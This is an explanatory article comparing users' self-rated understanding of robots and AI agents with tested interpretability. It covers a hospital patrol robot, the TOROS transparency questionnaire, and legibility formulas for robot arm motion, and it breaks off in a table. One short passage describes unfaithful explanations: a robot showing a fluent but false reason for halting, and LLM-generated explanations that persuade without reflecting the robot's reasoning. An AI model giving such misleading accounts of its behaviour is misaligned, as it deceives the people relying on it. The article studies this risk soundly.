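# Whether users' perceived transparency of AI agents matches their measured interpretability

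## What is being compared: ratings of transparency and tests of interpretability

An AI agent is a robot or program that chooses or recommends actions on its own, such as a cart that finds its way along a hospital corridor or a program that advises a doctor on a diagnosis. People who work beside such agents need some idea of what the agent is doing and why. Researchers in human-robot interaction and explainable AI (the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable) have spent years designing signals, displays and explanations to give them that idea. To find out whether a design works, researchers can ask users, usually on a questionnaire, how understandable, predictable and well explained they find the agent. The answers give the agent's *perceived transparency*. Researchers can also test whether users can predict and explain what the agent does, or take a technical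 measurement of the agent itself. The results give its *measured interpretability*.

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, collected ratings and test answers from the same people. Their robot patrolled a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients and sent an alarm to the staff's phones when it found someone on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. The nursing staff completed the sentence "My level of understanding of the robot is …" with a number from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). They were also asked what the robot would do after a "closed door" alarm, with five possible answers: it stays by the door, it carries on patrolling, it keeps out of the room until someone deals with the alarm, it leaves but raises a stronger alarm if it finds the door shut again, or none of these. A nurse could rate their understanding highly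 and still pick the wrong answer, or the reverse.

The number she circles is her *subjective understanding*, how well she believes she understands the agent. Her score on the questions is her *objective understanding*, how well her picture of the agent matches what it actually does. Gebellí and colleagues treat the rating as a statement of confidence in one's own objective understanding. This is helpful because it means a rating can be mistaken, unlike an expression of taste. Perceived transparency is closely related to subjective understanding, but it is a judgment about the agent ("this robot is predictable") rather than about oneself ("I understand this robot").

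### The vocabulary, with robots for examples

Every test of understanding probes the user's *mental model*, the picture of an agent's workings that the user relies on to explain and predict what it does. Kumar (2021), in *Understandable Robots*, borrows an example from Hellström and Bensch. A robot senses an obstacle on the floor and stops. A bystander who has not noticed the obstacle expects the robot to keep moving, so the robot flashes a red light to correct him. Kumar writes the gap between the robot's state and the human's picture of it as $|M_R - m_R|$. Nobody can compute this gap directly for a real person, so researchers sample it with questions, and a user's score depends a good deal on which questions they choose.

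Roboticists use two further terms for what an observer gets from movement alone. *Legibility* is how early and how confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. *Predictability* is how closely the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. The two can conflict. For example, when a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups placed side by side, an observer who knows the goal expects a straight reach, so that movement is predictable. An observer who doesn't know the goal will guess it sooner if the arm swings out to the left at the start, which makes the reach more legible but less predictable. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. A computer can also calculate legibility from a formula, without an observer present.

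*Simulatability* is how accurately a person can predict what an agent will do on a given input. If a nurse can predict whether the patrol robot will raise an alarm for any room and any schedule setting, she can simulate that part of its behavior, even if she doesn't know how its laser scanner works.

*Faithfulness* is the extent to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the behaviour. The patrol robot might halt because it has lost track of its position, while its screen reads "Waiting for a person to pass". This message is clear and may fully satisfy a nurse, but it is unfaithful. Mazzola and colleagues see this risk in robots that explain themselves through large language models, whose fluent explanations can convince a listener without reflecting the robot's internal reasoning.

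A *trust rating* is a user's questionnaire answer about how far they trust the agent. *Reliance* is whether the user follows the agent, and whether they do so when it is right and not when it is wrong. A nurse might give the patrol robot 7 out of 7 for trust and still ask a colleague to check before she walks to the room. Another might run to every alarm and never look into a room where the robot raised no alarm, which is dangerous if the robot sometimes misses a fall. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish over-reliance, in which users overlook the system's errors, from self-reliance, in which they ignore its correct advice. A higher trust rating is therefore desirable only if the agent deserves that trust.

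### Asking users, testing users, measuring the agent

Questionnaires range from a single item, like the one Gebellí and colleagues used, to published scales. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes the six-item Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale, which covers transparency, understanding of the current situation and projection of future states. TOROS is a scale specifically for robots. Such questionnaires are easy to administer and are the right tool for some purposes. A person who finds an agent baffling may stop looking at its explanations, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that preference and trust may predict whether users intend to pay attention to an AI system at all.

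A questionnaire cannot detect a mistake that the user does not know she is making. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that users were equally satisfied with informative and empty explanations, although those who got the informative ones scored higher on a test of their mental model. The timing of the questionnaire also matters. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of programs that recommend things to groups, participants rated two statements about their own understanding, answered six scored questions, and then rated their understanding again. The analysis used only the later ratings. That choice is defensible, but participants who struggled with the questions may have learned something about the limits of their knowledge, and most users of most robots never take such a test.

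Tests of users vary more. The closed-door question tests forward prediction, in which the researcher describes a situation and the user says what the agent will do. Other questions test whether users understand how the agent works. Gebellí and colleagues also asked how the robot detects a standing person, with plausible wrong answers among the options. In a test of error detection, researchers count how many of the agent's mistakes users catch. In a test of task performance, users do a job with the agent's help while researchers count correct decisions or failures, or measure the time taken.

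The usual test of a robot's gestures and lights is a forced choice. *Zoomorphic Gestures for Communicating Cobot States* (2021) had people watch videos of a cobot, a robot built to work alongside humans, and pick what each signal meant from a list. They were right 58.0% of the time for animal-like gestures, 58.5% for abstract gestures and 38.8% for light displays, and they rated the experience separately. The list makes the task easier than it would be for a factory worker, who has no options to choose from. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) partly addressed this problem by collecting descriptions in people's own words before the forced choice. For each of four robot arm motions, the most common answer was the state the designers intended, but recognition was uneven, with 47 participants choosing "confident" for the confident motion and only 29 choosing "curious" for the curious one.

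Participants can also do well on a test without understanding the system. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three made the same decisions on five images, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. However, the researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers gave the more reasonable explanations. A participant could therefore do well by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible, a rule that might fail badly on other images.

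Most tests of this sort stand in for something else that the researcher cares about more. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by their distance from real use:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real people on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay people can replace the doctors. Forward simulation belongs here: the participant sees an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is true. So does counterfactual simulation, where the participant has to say what must change for the model to give some other, desired output.
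- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher takes a formal property, sparsity for example, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term "proxy tasks" for evaluations without people. Buçinca and colleagues, and later Gebellí and colleagues, use it for simplified tests of users. Their meaning is more useful for studying what users understand. In this sense, a *proxy task* is a simplified test that researchers use in place of the real task for which they want users to understand the system.

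A proxy task makes people attend to the agent, which they may not do at work. In a 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues showed online participants photographs of plates of food with explanations from a simulated AI. In one experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide about it. In another, they made the decision themselves with the AI's recommendation. When predicting, they trusted and preferred explanations by example, which were pictures of similar plates. When deciding, they trusted and preferred a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, although they spotted the AI's errors better with the examples. Results on the proxy task therefore did not predict which explanations people would prefer on the real one, and their preference on the real one did not predict their performance. This is a single study about the fat in food, but the mechanism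 it suggests, the effort of paying attention, is probably not specific to food.

Technical measurements don't require users. A researcher can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the process it describes, count the rules or variables in a model, or compute the legibility of a planned motion. The results are repeatable and don't depend on whether users like the agent, but they do depend on the assumptions behind the measurement. Computed legibility, for example, relies on a mathematical model of how an observer infers goals, and real observers may infer them differently. Model size is also hard to interpret, because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, it is unclear how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples against which it compares new cases). They recommend measures without users mainly for kinds of model that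 experiments with people have already shown to be understandable. Faithfulness does not measure whether people understand an explanation, and a perfectly faithful account of a neural network may be far too technical for a nurse to follow.

### One word, two measurements

The name of a measure does not show whether it is a rating or a test score. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that reveal something of their inner workings. It found that researchers use several words, including "transparency", "expressivity" and "communicability", for much the same idea, and that they also use the same words for different ideas. The review groups the measurements under trust, which researchers took by self-report; robustness, often a count of successes; and efficiency, the time or number of steps to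 finish a task. It also warns that "accuracy" means different things in different papers. In one study of a robot with coloured lights, according to the review, "accuracy" was people's rating of their own ability to predict the robot, and so a measure of trust.

The warning is sound, but the example appears to be wrong. The example is *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing Through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018), in which 42 people watched nine videos of CoBot, a robot that runs errands in an office building. After each video, they chose among four accounts of what the robot was doing or why, only one of which was correct. Half the participants saw the robot with its lights on and half with its lights off. The study's "accuracy" is a test score, the share of correct choices, which was 75.66% with lights and 56.08% without. Participants separately rated their confidence in each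 answer, and these self-ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Reviewers who read 32 papers closely seem to have mistaken a test for an opinion, which suggests that the labels do little to prevent this confusion.

The same study's other results make it harder to say whether ratings and tests agree. People who saw the lights reported a larger increase in their trust in robots, but their absolute trust, in CoBot and in robots generally, was not significantly different. In a further experiment, Baraka and Veloso stood the robot by an elevator with a request for help on its screen. When the lights were on, 17 of 30 passers-by pressed the button, compared with 7 of 30 when they were off. The ratings therefore agree with the test if we use the change in trust, but not if we use confidence. With 42 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in confidence.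 Baraka and Veloso also suggest that confidence did not differ because each participant saw only one version of the robot and had no worse one to compare it with.

Medicine has the same difficulty with the word "understanding". *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) uses that heading for both agreement with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable" and an error score, which is the difference between the weight a model gave each feature and the weight the user thought it gave. One study in the review collected both a self-rating and the error score. Even Doshi-Velez and Kim include, alongside forward simulation, a task in which people pick the better of two explanations, which measures preference. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who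 found that the results of user studies were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and joint performance, and attributed this mainly to the variety of methods. Some of the inconsistency may well be real, though, and better methods will not remove it if ratings and tests measure different things.

### Three senses of "match"

The claim that ratings match tests can mean any of three things. The *levels* may agree, so that people who say they understand most of what the robot does really do. The ratings may rank *users* correctly, so that those who rate their understanding higher also score higher. Or the ratings may rank *designs* correctly, so that the interface with the higher average rating is also the one whose users score higher. Which sense matters depends on the decision. A ward manager deciding which nurses need a second tutorial needs ratings that rank users correctly,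 while an engineer choosing between two interfaces needs ratings that rank designs correctly.

A hypothetical example shows how ratings of transparency can differ from tests of interpretability. A hospital tries two phone interfaces for its patrol robot, each with a different group of nurses. Nurses using interface A rate their understanding 5.8 out of 7 on average and correctly predict 50% of the robot's actions. Nurses using interface B rate theirs 4.9 on average and correctly predict 70%.

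To compare levels, ratings can be rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. A's average rating is then 0.80 and B's is 0.65. Gebellí and colleagues, who also put ratings and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, advise caution about comparing the two directly because they are produced in different ways, and they prefer to compare trends. So the gap between A's rating of 0.80 and its score of 0.50 doesn't by itself show that its users are overconfident. A nurse who knows nothing about the robot and says so gets a rating of 0, but she will get about 20% of five-option questions right by guessing. Whoever writes the test can also raise everyone's score by choosing easier questions, without improving anyone's understanding of the robot.

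Now suppose that ratings do sort the users of each interface, and that every extra point of rating goes with 10 more percentage points of correct prediction. For a user who gives the rating *r*, the expected score is then

- with interface A: 50 + 10 × (*r* − 5.8)
- with interface B: 70 + 10 × (*r* − 4.9)

A researcher who studied either interface alone would correctly find that people who feel they understand the robot tend to understand it better. But a hospital that chose between the interfaces by their ratings would buy A, and its nurses would predict the robot's actions less well than with B. Users who give a rating of 5.8 predict 50% of the actions with A and 79% with B, so the same rating reflects different levels of understanding.

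Analysing all the users together may not reveal that the ratings favour the worse interface. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the ratings within each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The covariance between ratings and scores, which has the same sign as the correlation, is then the sum of two parts. Differences among users of the same interface contribute 10 × 1² = 10. The difference between the interfaces contributes −0.45 × 10 = −4.5, because each group's average rating is 0.45 points from the overall average and its average score is 10 percentage points from the overall average in the opposite direction. The sum is 5.5, so the pooled correlation is positive. If the standard deviation of the ratings were only half a point, the first part would be 2.5 and the sum −2, so the pooled correlation would be negative even though the average rating and score for each interface were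 unchanged.

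## A questionnaire for robot transparency

Gebellí and colleagues asked nurses to rate their understanding of the patrol robot with one number. One nurse may have thought about what the robot was doing, and another about why it was doing it. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* that a single question can't cover all of this, and they built a longer questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). Their 2024 preprint of this work has the same main figures, and the journal version adds some checks that a reviewer asked for.

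Explainable AI already had Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale, on which users rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough. A 30-item explainability survey, discussed below, also focuses on explanations. But many robots explain nothing, so people have to judge them by how they move. The TOROS questionnaire covers both explanations and movement.

### From 64 statements to 26

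Angelopoulos and colleagues started with 64 statements, 16 for each of four aspects of transparency: legibility, predictability, explainability and meta-understanding, their term for the sense of having an overall picture of how the robot works. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements are about the robot ("The robot's behavior is predictable") and others are about the person answering ("I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves"), so TOROS mixes perceived transparency with subjective understanding.

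In the first experiment, 322 people recruited online each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of low and high explainability, legibility and predictability. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike. They first discarded statements that belonged only weakly to any group or about equally to two, including "The robot's functioning is transparent". They then discarded near-duplicates, including "I can predict what the robot will do next". This left 26 statements in three groups, and meta-understanding was no longer a separate group.

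| Factor | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"; "I am unsure what the robot does" |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions"; "I feel informed about the robot's activities" |
| Predictability | 9 | "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions"; "The robot's next steps are clear to me" |

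The questionnaire uses these names somewhat differently from roboticists. Legibility in robot motion concerns how early an observer can infer the robot's goal, but none of the Illegibility statements is about timing, and several are about the robot's inner workings. The Predictability statements mostly measure whether people feel able to foresee the robot's actions, which they can feel even when their predictions are wrong.

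A reviewer for the journal suspected that Illegibility was not a real factor, because eight of its ten statements are negative and people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject. Angelopoulos and colleagues responded by testing a model with one factor for positively worded statements and one for negatively worded ones. This model and a model with a single transparency factor both fitted the data from their second experiment worse than the three-factor model in all three languages. This is good evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the three factors. Wording could still account for some of the separation between Illegibility and the other two, and ruling that out would take a model that allows for both content and wording.

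### Two videos of Pepper

For the second experiment, the researchers translated the 26 statements into German and Italian and recruited 927 new participants. After exclusions, 901 remained, about 300 for each language. Each participant watched one of two videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving with either low or high transparency, and then filled in the questionnaire.

The high-transparency video scored about 2 points higher on the 7-point scale. This is a difference of 1.99 standard deviations (*d* = 1.99), which is very large by the standards of psychology. If ratings are normally distributed, the average viewer of the high-transparency video rated Pepper as more transparent than about 98% of those who watched the other video did. The effect was largest for Explainability (*d* = 2.91), followed by Predictability (1.62) and Illegibility (1.13). Some of the Explainability effect may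 come from viewers reporting what the robot did, since people will disagree that a robot "provides detailed explanations of its actions" if it explains little or nothing.

Reliability was also high. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements within a factor and has a maximum of 1, was about .93 for all three factors in the first experiment and between .92 and .95 in the second. These figures are high partly because some statements closely paraphrase each other, and partly because each sample combined people who had seen very different versions of the robot, which makes answers to all the statements rise and fall together. Alpha would probably be lower among people who had all used the same robot.

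Another difficulty with the experiment is that people rated Pepper's predictability after watching it reach its goal, and people tend to believe in hindsight that they saw an outcome coming. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected that this might push all the Predictability ratings towards the top and hide the difference between the videos. It did not, which counts in the questionnaire's favour. Hindsight may still have raised both groups' ratings, and someone who agrees afterwards that the robot was easy to anticipate may not have anticipated what it would do.

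### Explanations moved every rating

The first experiment varied explainability, legibility and predictability separately to test whether each change affected the matching ratings. The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a change accounts for, excluding variation due to the other changes.

| What the researchers varied | Illegibility ratings | Explainability ratings | Predictability ratings |
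|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | .13 | .23 | .12 |
| Legibility | .03 | .02 | .02 |
| Predictability | .07 | .04 | .07 |

Varying the robot's explanations had the largest effect on all three sets of ratings. It changed Predictability ratings more than varying predictability did (.12 against .07), and Illegibility ratings much more than varying legibility did (.13 against .03). If each factor responded only to its own aspect of the robot, the table's cells pairing it with other aspects would be close to zero.

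The comparison for Illegibility is better supported than the one for Predictability. By a rough calculation from the published figures, better explanations raised Predictability ratings by about 0.8 points out of 7, and higher predictability raised them by about 0.6. That gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. For Illegibility, the corresponding shifts are about 0.9 points for explanations and 0.4 for legibility, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. We can say with confidence that explanations mattered more than legibility for how legible the robot seemed, and at least roughly as much as predictability for how predictable it seemed.

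One reading is that a robot that explains itself seems open and competent, which may lead people to rate it higher on everything, including how predictable it is. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the Predictability factor by itself, because a designer could raise its score by making the robot talk more.

But the explainability manipulation may have been stronger. The difference between low and high explainability can't be measured in the same unit as the difference between low and high legibility, and nothing in the design made the two equal. The legibility manipulation had little effect on any rating, including those it was meant to change, which suggests that it was weak. Each manipulation also had its largest effect on its own factor, though by a very small margin for legibility and predictability. This is some evidence that people were not just giving the robot one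 overall rating.

A difference in strength cannot explain why explanations affected Predictability ratings at all. They may have done so because explanations often contain information about what the robot will do next. Someone who hears a robot say that its battery is low has reason to expect it to head for the charger. In that case the higher rating is correct, because the person can predict the robot better.

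To distinguish this from a general good impression, researchers could stop the story before the robot reaches the charging station and ask where it will go. If people who had read the explanation predicted more accurately, their higher ratings would be justified. Otherwise, the explanation would have raised only their confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues collected only ratings, so their data fit either result.

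They conclude, somewhat differently, that any manipulation of transparency mostly affects perceived explainability. The results from the Pepper videos fit this conclusion, but those from the picture stories don't, because varying legibility or predictability there affected Explainability ratings the least. Their more cautious claim, that making a robot more predictable does more than make it seem more predictable, is well supported.

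### What validating a questionnaire means

Validating a questionnaire means collecting evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Several standard kinds of evidence support TOROS. People answer related statements consistently, the three factors found in one sample fit a second sample reasonably well, and the ratings change when researchers change the robot. The ratings also correlate with trust and acceptance, which transparency is supposed to increase.

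None of this requires the statements to have right answers. The article reports an "item difficulty" for each statement and plots the "probability of a correct response", but these terms come from exam analysis. No response to "The robot's behavior is predictable" is correct or incorrect here, and the difficulty figure only reflects how favourably people answered. People who all confidently misunderstood the robot in the same way could give consistent answers with the expected three factors, and rate the robot highly for both transparency and trust.

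The researchers set out to measure *perceived* transparency, so this is a problem only when others use the ratings as evidence of understanding. Angelopoulos and colleagues come close to encouraging that when they suggest using TOROS to track how people's understanding of a robot changes with experience. Someone who works with a robot for a month may well grow more comfortable with it and rate it as more predictable without getting any better at predicting it. The paper's suggestion that experimenters use TOROS to check whether a change to a robot was noticeable is much safer, because the two experiments demonstrated that use.

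The evidence from trust is also more mixed than the article suggests. The overall TOROS score correlated with trust in the robot's performance at .68 among English speakers and .59 among German speakers, but only .32 among Italian speakers. Its correlation with moral trust (roughly, whether the robot seems honest and well-meaning) was .05 among Italian speakers. Each correlation pools viewers of both videos, so part of it reflects the difference between the videos rather than differences among people who saw the same robot.

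Another reviewer asked why anyone needs TOROS if it correlates so strongly with existing measures of trust and acceptance. The reply was that the videos affected TOROS ratings far more (*d* = 1.99 for transparency) than ratings of performance trust (*d* = 0.73) or acceptance (*d* = 0.44). This is a fair answer because, although transparency and trust ratings overlap, a researcher who wants to know whether people noticed a change in a robot's openness should ask about that directly.

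The size of the video effect is also partly due to the choice of story. Before the main experiments, the researchers tested four scenarios on 66 people and kept the one with the greatest contrast between low and high transparency. In that scenario, a robot going to its charger, a single transparency rating rose from 3.5 when all three aspects were low to 6.2 when all were high. The rating rose only from 5.0 to 5.5 for a robot throwing away an apple core and for one switching on a light, and it fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.8, for a robot hanging up a guest's coat. These numbers are very noisy, with six to ten people per version, and picking a clear scenario is a sensible way to test whether a questionnaire can detect any difference. But the Pepper videos used the same scenario, so *d* = 1.99 is a poor guide to the effect a designer should expect from an ordinary improvement to an ordinary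 robot. Everyone in both experiments was also a bystander looking at pictures or a video, and Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend further validation with people who interact directly with a robot.

### Why scores in different languages are hard to compare

Suppose two thermometers have degrees of the same size, but one always reads three degrees higher. Either can show how much a room has warmed up, but you can't find out which of two rooms is warmer just by putting one thermometer in each and comparing the readings.

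In all three language versions of TOROS, the statements form the same three groups, and a given increase in perceived transparency goes with about the same increase in ratings. But people who find a robot equally transparent may give different ratings depending on their language, for example because a statement is easier to agree with in translation or because speakers of one language are more willing to use the ends of the scale. Statisticians call this metric invariance without scalar invariance.

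German speakers rated Pepper about 0.3 points more transparent than English speakers did. Because of the invariance problem, this may mean that Pepper seemed clearer to them, or only that the German wording of the statements leads to higher ratings. The difference came mainly from Illegibility, but the article's description of those scores is contradictory. Germans are described as scoring below English speakers, and English speakers below Italians, yet Germans and Italians are said not to differ. The reported confidence intervals fit a simpler pattern, in which German and Italian speakers both found Pepper about two thirds of a point more legible than English speakers did.

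Comparisons within a language are much safer. The high-transparency video scored higher in all three languages, and its effect on the overall rating did not differ significantly in size between them. A company could therefore use the German version to choose between two designs for German customers, but it should not conclude from raw scores that its robot is more transparent to German users than to British ones.

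### Putting video clips in order

An earlier measure from some of the same researchers does include a task with right answers. In the Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST), published in 2023, people watch clips of a robot's activity and try to put them in chronological order. They also answer short questions about what the robot intended, what they expected it to do, and how confident they were about its intention. The ordering task is worth up to 6 points and the questions up to 2. For a video cut into four clips, people earn 2 points each for correctly placing the first and last clips, and 1 point for each of the middle two.

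*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (Nair, Rossi and Rossi) used the task to compare different explanations of a robot that folds and moves cloths. Some participants got no explanations, while others got short ones ("Picking the cloth") or detailed ones ("Picking the cloth from the right side"), either in real time throughout the video or only as an alert when something changed. Short real-time explanations had the highest average score, 7.19 out of 8, compared with 6.63 for no explanation. Detailed real-time explanations had the lowest, 5.75.

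No difference between the conditions was statistically significant. After quality checks, the short-explanation group had 10 people and the smallest group had 6. The short-explanation group led the no-explanation group by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nair and colleagues call the results preliminary, but their suggestion that a short explanation is enough to improve transparency is stronger than the data support. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because someone who reads "Picking the cloth" on one clip and "Placing the cloth" on another can put them in order by common sense, without understanding the robot's movements.

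Another problem with HRIVST is that different results can produce the same total. A person who puts four clips in perfect order but earns nothing on the questions scores 6, as does a person who swaps the two middle clips but earns full marks on the questions. Nair and colleagues describe the measure as subjective, although most of its points come from a task with a correct answer. If researchers reported the ordering score and the confidence answers separately, and also gave the same people TOROS, they could check whether those who find a robot predictable are better at working out what it did.

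## Robot motion: legibility computed, tested and rated

Researchers can compare ratings and tests more closely with robot arms than with the cloth-folding videos, because there is a formula for how legible an arm's motion is. They can compute how legible a reach should be, measure how soon observers guess its goal, and ask the observers how clear they found it.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legibility as inferring a robot's goal from its movement, and predictability as inferring its movement from its goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full derivation and describes the experiments in detail.

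### From a movement to a score

Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot is reaching for the one on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent inefficiency as a cost. For a path $\xi$ with velocity $\xi'(t)$ at time $t$, the cost is

$$C[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \xi'(t)^2\,dt$$

In open space, a straight line at constant speed minimizes the cost function $C$. The predictability score of a path $\xi$ is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so paths with lower $C$ count as more predictable.

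Now suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, and an observer wants to know which cup it is heading for. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cup $G$ is proportional to how likely that cup was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the observed movement would be if the robot were heading for it. To work out the second quantity, Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path to the cup, treat costlier paths as exponentially less likely, and ask what share of the total belongs to paths that begin with the observed movement. Adding up every path is hard, so they approximate the sums using the cheapest ones. If $V_G(X)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $X$ to $G$, the result is

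$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \exp\big(V_G(S) - C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G)$$

The exponent is the negative of the extra cost of reaching a cup by way of the observed movement instead of by the best path there from the start. Suppose the arm has swung out to the right, so that the extra cost is 0.15 units for the right cup and 1.00 units for the left. If the cups were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the right cup is $e^{-0.15}/(e^{-0.15}+e^{-1.00})$, or about .70.

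The legibility score averages this probability for the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for early moments, because an observer can tell the goal by the end of almost any path. A simplified example has three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Moment | Weight | Probability of the right cup, direct reach | Probability of the right cup, exaggerated reach |
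|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | .5 | .7 |
| Middle | 2 | .6 | .9 |
| Late | 1 | .9 | 1.0 |

The direct reach scores (3 × .5 + 2 × .6 + 1 × .9) / 6 = .60. The exaggerated reach scores (3 × .7 + 2 × .9 + 1 × 1.0) / 6 = .82. Nearly all the gain comes from the early and middle moments.

When several people watch a robot from different places, a movement that is clear to one may be ambiguous to another. *Understanding Robots* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2021) presents a model that aims to make the robot's intentions clear to each person. Averaging the legibility scores from each viewpoint can hide a low score for one person. For example, a path that scores .82 for one person and .40 for another has a higher average than a path that scores .60 for both, even though the robot's intention is unclear to the second person.

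### Why a legible path can be unpredictable

The direct reach scores poorly on legibility because its first part would also be a sensible way to start reaching for the left cup. Swinging out to the right rules out that cup sooner, but it is less efficient, which lowers the predictability score. Whether legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. If the cups are far apart, a direct reach is already clear. If there are three cups in a row and the robot wants the middle one, the direct reach is also the most legible, because leaning either way would suggest one of the others.

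Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people's responses show the same conflict. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online service for small paid tasks, and showed them slowed-down videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Each reach had a direct version and an exaggerated version.

In a legibility test, one set of participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal, then named it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing at random times would score 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The small effect is not too surprising for HERB, since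 the formula gave its two reaches similar legibility scores, .67 and .63.

Other participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. On average, they rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher, as the formula implied. The effect was clear for the dot and probably also held for the human (the printed *p*-value is .28, apparently a misprint for .028). It did not hold for HERB. People found its exaggerated reach at least as predictable as its direct one.

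This seems to have happened because people didn't expect HERB to reach in a straight line. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected, each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to approach from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The predictability formula failed for HERB because its assumption about efficiency was wrong for these observers. The legibility score relies on the same assumption, so it is a little surprising that it still predicted who would guess sooner.

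### When exaggeration goes too far

The legibility formula has a flaw that becomes serious when a planner tries to maximize the score. The cost of the movement so far is the same whichever cup the robot is heading for, so it cancels when we compare the cups. If flourishes had added 2 units of cost before the arm reached the same point at the same time, both detours would grow by 2 and the probability of the right cup would still be .70. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the cups, so the formula can't represent an observer who thinks that the robot is broken or wants neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa show that, with two goals, the planner can always raise the score by swinging further out, however strange the path becomes.

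In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) proposed capping the cost of the path as a remedy. To find a sensible cap, they made seven paths for the dot, from the direct one to one with a cap of 320, and collected 297 usable responses to the stop-the-video test. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. They did not fall significantly even at 320, although the researchers had expected people to become confused.

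At the highest cap, people mostly answered almost immediately or waited until the end, so their scores revealed little about their confusion in the middle of the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa then ran a follow-up with 90 people, who watched the first half of a path, guessed the goal, rated their confidence, and said how strongly they believed that the robot was going for neither object. Success and confidence were both higher at a cap of 40 than at 320, and fewer people suspected that the robot was going for neither. (The printed *p*-value for confidence, .45, must be another misprint, because the *t*-value beside it, 2.43, corresponds to about .02.) The confidence measure counted confident wrong answers against a path, so it combined people's self-ratings with their test performance.

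Beyond a cap of 40, the computed score continued to rise, the test score stayed flat, and people became less sure of what they were seeing. Asking people revealed doubts that the original test missed, because a test of when people commit to a guess can't detect doubts that arise afterward.

### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had participants work with a robot and rate how legible it was, neither of which the earlier participants had done. Each of the 18 participants worked with the robot to put together tea orders. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour. The sooner participants could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start.

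Each participant did the task three times, once each with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything but takes no account of an observer. The researchers balanced the sequence of motion types across participants. Each round had four orders. Participants already knew the robot's goal in the second and fourth, and in the first the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to be clear. The third order, with the cups close together, was therefore the main test of whether the motion made the robot's goal clear.

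The main measure was coordination time, from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Participants also rated each kind of motion on several scales and, at the end of the study, said which "program" they were fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred.

| Measure | Predictable compared with functional | Legible compared with predictable |
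|---|---|---|
| Coordination time | Shorter | Shorter, by 33% |
| Total task time | Shorter | No significant difference |
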